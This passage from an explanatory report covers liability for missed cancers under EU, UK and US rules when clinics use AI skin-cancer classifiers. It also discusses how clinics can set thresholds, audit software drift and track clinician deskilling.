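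The results are a weaker guide outside the US. In England, a judge decides a clinical negligence claim without a jury. The German doctors in Tacconelli's study judged the fictional doctor more leniently overall than the US public did, but both groups thought it more reasonable to follow an AI's advice to give usual care than to reject it.

### Strict liability in the European Union

Patients in the EU will soon find it easier to get compensation from software makers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) imposes strict liability on manufacturers of defective products and explicitly counts software as a product, including cloud software. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a product that is substantially modified, including by a software update, counts as new.

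A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. For a product whose purpose is to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, courts must consider whether it failed to do so. This arguably applies to a classifier for detecting cancer.

One missed melanoma wouldn't prove a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect software to catch every cancer. A patient would have a stronger case if the software performed well below its stated sensitivity, or if it failed on dark skin and the maker sold it for use on everyone. A product doesn't become defective just because a more accurate one comes out. A maker can't avoid liability for an unsafe product by listing every possible failure in the instructions.

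The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once a patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The Directive's preamble lists machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity. Under the preamble, a patient need not explain how an AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

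A company also remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce after the sale. It can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products.

Two provisions would make a defence like HeartWise's much harder. No contract can limit the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If defective software and a dermatologist's carelessness both contributed to the injury, the carelessness does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, though national law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from the clinic. A company therefore can't avoid paying just because its instructions left the final decision to a clinician.

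A hospital that built its own classifier could also be strictly liable for the classifier's defects, because the Directive's definition of a manufacturer includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use.

The Directive doesn't change the law on clinicians' negligence. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on fault easier to prove. For example, courts could have presumed in some cases that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a dermatologist for trusting or overruling an AI must still rely on national negligence law.

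The EU's AI Act affects liability indirectly, because courts must presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered. The Act's rules for high-risk AI, such as those on training data and human oversight, could count as such rules. But a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date is meant for AI in products that already need safety certification, which include most diagnostic software. Until then, patients can point to breaches of the existing rules on medical devices.

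### When no clinician saw the image

When software discharges NHS patients autonomously, there is no clinician whose judgement a court can assess. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable because a clinician made the final decision, but that reasoning does not apply to autonomous discharge.

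The UK has no special liability rule for this situation, so ordinary negligence law applies. Under English law, a clinician isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did and that opinion has a logical basis. A patient whom DERM wrongly discharged would probably sue the NHS trust over its decision to use the software or the way it ran the service. The trust could argue in its defence that NICE recommends DERM as an option and allows autonomous use. This defence would be much weaker if staff had photographed a lesion that the trust's rules excluded, or had skipped the clinician review that NICE calls for in patients with black or brown skin.

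Consent could also become an issue, because English law requires clinicians to tell patients about significant risks and reasonable alternatives. A patient could argue that they would have waited for a dermatologist if the trust had told them how often the software misses cancer.

It is harder to predict whether a claim against the company that makes the AI would succeed. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but it is unclear whether the Act covers software that a customer uses online. The new EU Product Liability Directive covers software, but it doesn't apply in England.

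A patient with a missed melanoma might get no compensation if the software worked as specified, the photographs were good and the trust followed every rule. The same is already true when a careful dermatologist misses a cancer, but patients could find it harder to accept with autonomous software, because no person examined the image.

### Moving liability to makers and insurers

Doctors' organisations want software companies and hospitals to bear more of the risk. Healthcare providers are still liable in most US states when something goes wrong with an AI tool, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI said at a Newsweek summit (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws to shield doctors when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended. The AMA also wants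 AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how well their products perform. It wants hospitals and insurers that require doctors to use a particular tool to be responsible for that tool's harmful errors.

The AMA had published a broader framework a few weeks earlier. Its position is that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when they don't control how others develop and deploy it, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These contract terms can make a hospital cover a software company's legal losses.

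The best argument for this shift is that liability should fall on whoever can most easily prevent the harm. A company knows how it trained its classifier and where it fails, and it can correct a fault for every clinic at once, while a dermatologist can do none of this. But some errors are easier for others to prevent. Only the clinic can ensure that staff photograph the right lesions, and a dermatologist who sees an obvious melanoma can overrule a label of "benign".

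Shielding doctors from liability could therefore weaken a useful check. The effect would depend largely on what "used as intended" means. If the instructions tell dermatologists to examine every lesion independently, a dermatologist who accepts an all-clear without looking hasn't used the software as intended and would get no protection. If the instructions don't require this, the shield would protect doctors from liability for errors caused by automation bias. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit most from the change.

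Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small company could pay damages. Insurers could also encourage safer products by charging less to cover them. Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, already has malpractice insurance, and Anderson said at the summit that the state was considering shared liability. Such insurance would be difficult to price accurately because missed cancers are rare and often discovered years later, though an insurer that covered many clinics would see more of them than any single clinic does.

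None of these proposals would compensate a patient whose cancer a good tool and a careful clinician both missed. A no-fault fund could, and the EU's Directive allows member states to use such schemes when nobody is liable under its rules. The fund's designers would have to decide who pays. If every company and clinic paid the same amount per patient, those with more missed cancers would have no financial reason to improve.

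## How should a clinic organise, monitor and staff AI-assisted diagnosis?

A clinic can prevent some missed cancers, and the lawsuits that follow, by deciding in advance which lesions the software assesses, who sees its results and what happens when a clinician disagrees with them. The most detailed guidance is the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the American College of Radiology wrote with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine and approved in 2026. For dermatology, the Canadian Dermatology Association's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Dermatology* (2026) is shorter and mostly sets out principles. Both documents are expert opinion. Neither cites a trial in which clinics that followed such advice missed fewer cancers, although studies of the software support some of the advice.

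### The task, the lesions and the threshold

The American College of Radiology recommends that every practice have a governance group that approves each tool and can withdraw it. The group should include at least one imaging doctor, and the tool's maker should not take part in the discussion. The group should record what the tool is for and which patients and images are eligible. A small skin clinic won't have a data scientist, but the guidance allows one person to fill several roles or a region to share its specialists.

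Good evidence supports restricting which lesions the software assesses. Classifiers have done badly on diagnoses missing from their training data and on melanomas of the hands and feet, so a clinic without local results for palms and soles should exclude lesions there.

Under the guidance, practices should agree on acceptable performance before they test a tool, but it gives no figures. Suppose a clinic can choose between two thresholds for 1,000 referrals that include 60 cancers. One has 95% sensitivity and 45% specificity, and the other has 90% and 70%. The first catches three more cancers and raises 235 more false alarms, or about 78 for each extra cancer. The extra false alarms may be acceptable if each one means a dermatologist glances at a photograph, but may not be if each one means a biopsy. Many manufacturers fix the threshold, but the clinic can still choose what happens after a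 referral is flagged.

### One lesion in two clinics

Suppose a woman shows her GP a growing brown patch on her shoulder. It scores two on the referral checklist, one point below the threshold for urgent referral, and the GP puts the chance of cancer at 2%. If she sees a dermatologist, dermoscopy and a fuller history raise the estimate to 20%. The table shows how much the software from the earlier example (95% sensitivity, 45% specificity) should change each doctor's estimate, if its errors are unrelated to theirs.

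| | GP | Dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refer or reassure | Biopsy or not |
| Own estimate | 2% | 20% |
| After a flag | 3.4% | 30% |
| After a clearance | 0.2% | 2.7% |

NICE built its cancer referral guideline around a risk of about 3%, so a flag from the software is enough to justify referring the patient. If the software clears the lesion, nothing changes, because the GP was already going to reassure her. The software is therefore most useful here for catching lesions the GP would otherwise not refer. The GP should see the output before deciding, and should still refer any lesion that scores three or more, whatever the software shows. The evidence for this use is moderate. Inexperienced doctors gained most in the South Korean trial, but in the DermaSensor reader studies, GPs with the device referred more harmless lesions as well as more cancers, so the local hospital needs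 capacity for the extra referrals.

Neither answer changes the dermatologist's plan, because a 2.7% chance of melanoma is still a good reason for a biopsy. If the GP's practice and the hospital use the same product, a second flag adds almost no evidence, because the same network is classifying a similar picture of the same patch. The output is more useful for lesions the dermatologist was about to dismiss. A flag raises a 1% estimate only to 1.7%, which is too little for a biopsy but perhaps enough for another look. It makes sense to show the output after the dermatologist has recorded an opinion. The evidence that this order improves accuracy is weak, but the clinic gets a record it can learn from.

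The American College of Radiology would restrict AI to doctors who could do the same job without it and who can judge whether its output is right. This is opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the finding that novices gain most from AI. A GP meets this standard when using AI to help decide whom to refer, which GPs do every day, but a GP who can't interpret a dermoscopic image doesn't meet it when the software's label replaces a dermatologist's diagnosis.

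### What to do about disagreements

Professional guidance covers how to record disagreements in much more detail than how to resolve them. The Canadian association leaves the final interpretation to the clinician but doesn't explain when a clinician should reconsider.

The number of disagreements limits what a clinic can do about them. Suppose a dermatologist with 90% sensitivity and 75% specificity works with the same software, and their errors are independent. Among 1,000 referrals:

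| | Patients | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags, dermatologist clears | 393 | About 6 |
| Software clears, dermatologist suspects cancer | 108 | About 3 |

Biopsying everyone in the first row would mean about 68 unnecessary biopsies for each extra cancer found. Even having a colleague look at all 393 would take up much of that person's week. It would be better to set a second, higher threshold for alerts, so that the software interrupts only when it rates a lesion the dermatologist has cleared as highly suspicious. An alert of this kind in the German mammography programme appeared in only 0.9% of examinations. Skin clinics would need to test where to set their own threshold.

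In the second row, letting the software overrule the dermatologist's suspicion would spare about 105 people a biopsy but miss about three cancers. If the dermatologist suspects melanoma, the patient should still have a biopsy. For a small, slow-growing patch that might be a basal cell carcinoma, a follow-up appointment could be a reasonable compromise.

The rules on who may override the software should also depend on which mistake is worse. Anyone, including the healthcare assistant who takes the photograph, should be able to send a patient to a dermatologist even if the software has cleared them. In a specialist clinic, only a dermatologist should be able to dismiss a flag. No study has tested this rule, but an unnecessary appointment does much less harm than a missed melanoma.

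NHS England allows software to discharge patients autonomously, but the professional bodies are stricter about letting it act alone. The American College of Radiology advises against permanently storing an AI's output or passing it on until a qualified doctor has worked it into the report. It also warns that a wrong result in an online patient portal could frighten people.

### What to write down

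The American College of Radiology wants practices to log, in a standard form, whenever a doctor accepts, rejects or overrides the AI. Two lawyers writing in Physicians Practice (*How artificial intelligence could redefine the responsible practice of medicine*, 2026) expect the medical record to give the doctor's reason as well. The clinical value of such records is separate from their legal value and depends on what else the clinic stores.

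The number of times dermatologists override the software is nearly useless by itself, because a fall can mean better judgement or less checking. To tell which, a clinic needs to record the dermatologist's first diagnosis, the software's output and version, the final decision and, later, the biopsy result.

NICE asks NHS sites that use DERM for figures on the whole service, including the share of lesions eligible for the software, the number of biopsies and face-to-face appointments, and the time to diagnosis or discharge. These figures can show whether an accurate tool has only moved work from one queue to another.

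### Testing before launch

The advice to test AI locally is better supported than most of the other guidance. Google's mammography AI, for example, needed a different threshold when researchers installed it at NHS sites. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, recommends testing first on the department's own stored images, then running a limited trial before full deployment.

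Stored images also make up for the shortage of cancers. A clinic that sees 60 cancers a year can collect images of 150 from the past few years and run them all through the software in an afternoon. If the software flags 143 of them, its true sensitivity on similar images is probably between 90% and 98%. The test is still imperfect, because it includes only cancers that somebody was worried enough about to remove, and the clinic may have taken the stored images with a different camera.

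Staff need time to practise. NICE's *Implementation considerations* advises sites to finish training and set-up before they start collecting data, so that beginners' mistakes don't distort the results.

### Changes in the camera, the software and the patients

A tool that passes its first test can get worse later, which engineers call drift. The US regulator, the FDA, lists changes in patients, clinical practice and input data among the causes, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA warned that performance "may change or degrade over time" and advised manufacturers to have a monitoring plan, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The agency's device centre has said it will finalise the guidance, MedTech Dive reports, although the FDA has put it on the "B-list"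 of its publication plans. In Great Britain, rules in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA.

These duties fall on manufacturers, who may not know that a clinic has bought new phones, so the clinic has to check for itself whether the change affects the software. It can photograph each lesion with both the old and new phones for a few weeks and compare the results.

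Software updates are easier to check. The clinic can rerun its 150 stored cancer cases through each new version and immediately see any that the old version flagged but the new one clears. The American College of Radiology says manufacturers should warn customers before a new version is installed, and users should have extra training after each update.

### How many cancers it takes to notice a decline

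Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 95% to 90% in use. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clinic needs about this many confirmed cancers:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) ÷ (0.95 − 0.90)]² ≈ 150

The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. If 6% of urgent referrals are cancer, as in the earlier example, that means 2,500 referrals. If a quarter of referrals are also ineligible for the software, as at NHS sites using DERM, the total rises to about 3,300.

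The clinic would count missed cancers. Out of 150 cancers, it should expect the tool to miss seven or eight at 95% sensitivity and 15 at 90%. A sensible rule is to investigate if the tool misses 13 or more. A tool still at 95% would reach that threshold about 4% of the time, and one that had fallen to 90% would reach it about 75% of the time. The 75% is slightly below the target because the formula is approximate.

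A clinic with 1,000 eligible referrals a year would need two and a half years to get an answer. Ten such clinics could get one in three months by pooling their records, plus the time it takes for missed cancers to be discovered. Pooling is the only realistic way to detect a fault in the software itself. But it can also hide a fault at one site, such as a badly focused camera, because the results from nine good clinics will dilute those from the tenth.

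Even national data may include too few cancers from some patient groups. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses, so finding 150 cancers in these groups would require records of more than 30,000 skin cancers overall.

Radiology already has a pooled system, a registry called Assess-AI that American College of Radiology staff run. It covers 12 uses, including brain bleeds and neck fractures, but none involve skin. The registry compares an AI's findings with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports, so if radiologists start to accept the AI's mistakes, their reports will agree with it more often and the AI will appear to have improved. A skin registry could use biopsy results instead, at least for the lesions that surgeons remove.

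### Finding the cancers that the software cleared

The audit works only if the clinic learns about missed cancers. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 90%, so that the software misses 10 cancers in every 100, but only five of those 10 patients come back to the same hospital. The clinic would record 90 flagged cancers and five missed ones, calculate a sensitivity of 94.7%, and conclude that nothing had changed.

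Searching pathology records and the cancer registry for all cleared patients would be a more productive way to find missed cancers than calling back a random sample. In the earlier example, three of 426 cleared patients had cancer, so a 10% sample would contain only 0.3 cancers on average. The clinic would search after a year and again later, since a slow-growing cancer can take longer to appear.

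While it waits, a clinic can watch figures that change faster. The software in the example flags 57% of lesions. If that dropped to 50%, the clinic could detect the change with about 280 lesions, at the same error rates as before. The drop might only mean that GPs were referring more harmless moles, but it would be a good reason to inspect the photographs. The American College of Radiology also tells practices to decide in advance who can switch a tool off and to plan how to work without it.

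### Do clinicians lose skill?

Working without the software will be harder if clinicians have grown used to it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three months after.

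| | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | After, with AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that the endoscopists had become less motivated and focused when working without the AI.

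But the study did not randomly assign endoscopists to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argues that the workload could explain the fall in detection, and doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months. The doctors may instead have changed their habits.

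The last column of the table supports the sceptics. If the endoscopists had lost some skill and nothing else had changed, switching the AI on should have made up for at least part of the loss, and it may have. But earlier trials found that AI raised detection by about eight points, and here detection with AI was still below the level before AI was introduced. That gap could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas or if tired doctors were missing more of them. Detection also fell furthest at the two centres where it had started highest, which the researchers acknowledge could be regression to the mean.

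Budzyń and two co-authors called their study "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about it. Two other studies have since followed endoscopists for longer. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

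| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. But for the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The inexperienced group had also gained months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The Norwegians had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

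*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, is closer to the Polish situation because only half the examination rooms had AI. Unaided detection did not decline, and endoscopists who had started with high detection rates continued to improve. Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so this study doesn't prove that AI is harmless either.

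Together, these studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely in colonoscopy, but a smaller one is possible. None of them involved skin, where the doctor usually judges a lesion that someone has already noticed, whereas in colonoscopy the doctor has to search for lesions.

### Can AI teach?

Software could also make clinicians better when they work without it. Medical students in the 2020 skin-lesion study improved after a lecturer taught them to check the skin around a lesion, as the network did. In the Norwegian study, by contrast, researchers detected no improvement in inexperienced endoscopists who had worked alongside AI for months. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared after the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist did each examination. Explicit lessons may teach clinicians more than working with AI does, but two studies of such different tasks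 can't settle this.

A Danish trial tested a teaching app for GPs. Herlev Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence Augmented Training in Skin Cancer Diagnostics for General Practitioners (AISC-GP)* describes a plan to randomise 90 GPs, three-quarters of them to an app with quizzes on more than 10,000 lesions and feedback on their own cases. The trial has finished, but its registry entry gives no results. Even a clear success would not show how much the AI contributed, because the same GPs also received feedback from human experts and biopsies.

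### Keeping some practice without AI

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, recommend regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. For trainees, the Canadian Dermatology Association wants residency programmes to adopt assessments that put independent reasoning first. All of this is opinion, since no study has compared clinics that preserve unaided practice with clinics that don't.

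Switching off a helpful tool also disadvantages the patients who attend that day. A dermatology clinic can avoid most of this harm by having dermatologists record their own diagnosis before they see the software's, and by testing them on stored images with known diagnoses. Recording a diagnosis first gives them unaided practice at every appointment, provided they take that first answer seriously. About 125 stored images, or ten a month for a year, would be enough to detect a fall in one dermatologist's accuracy from 75% to 65%, with the same error rates as in the audit.

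If a clinic lets software discharge patients, its dermatologists and trainees stop seeing ordinary moles and may forget how varied harmless lesions can be. The clinic could mix a random 5% of the cases the software cleared into the dermatologists' queue without labelling them. In the example of 1,000 referrals, that would be about 21 cases, costing roughly £360 at £17 per review.
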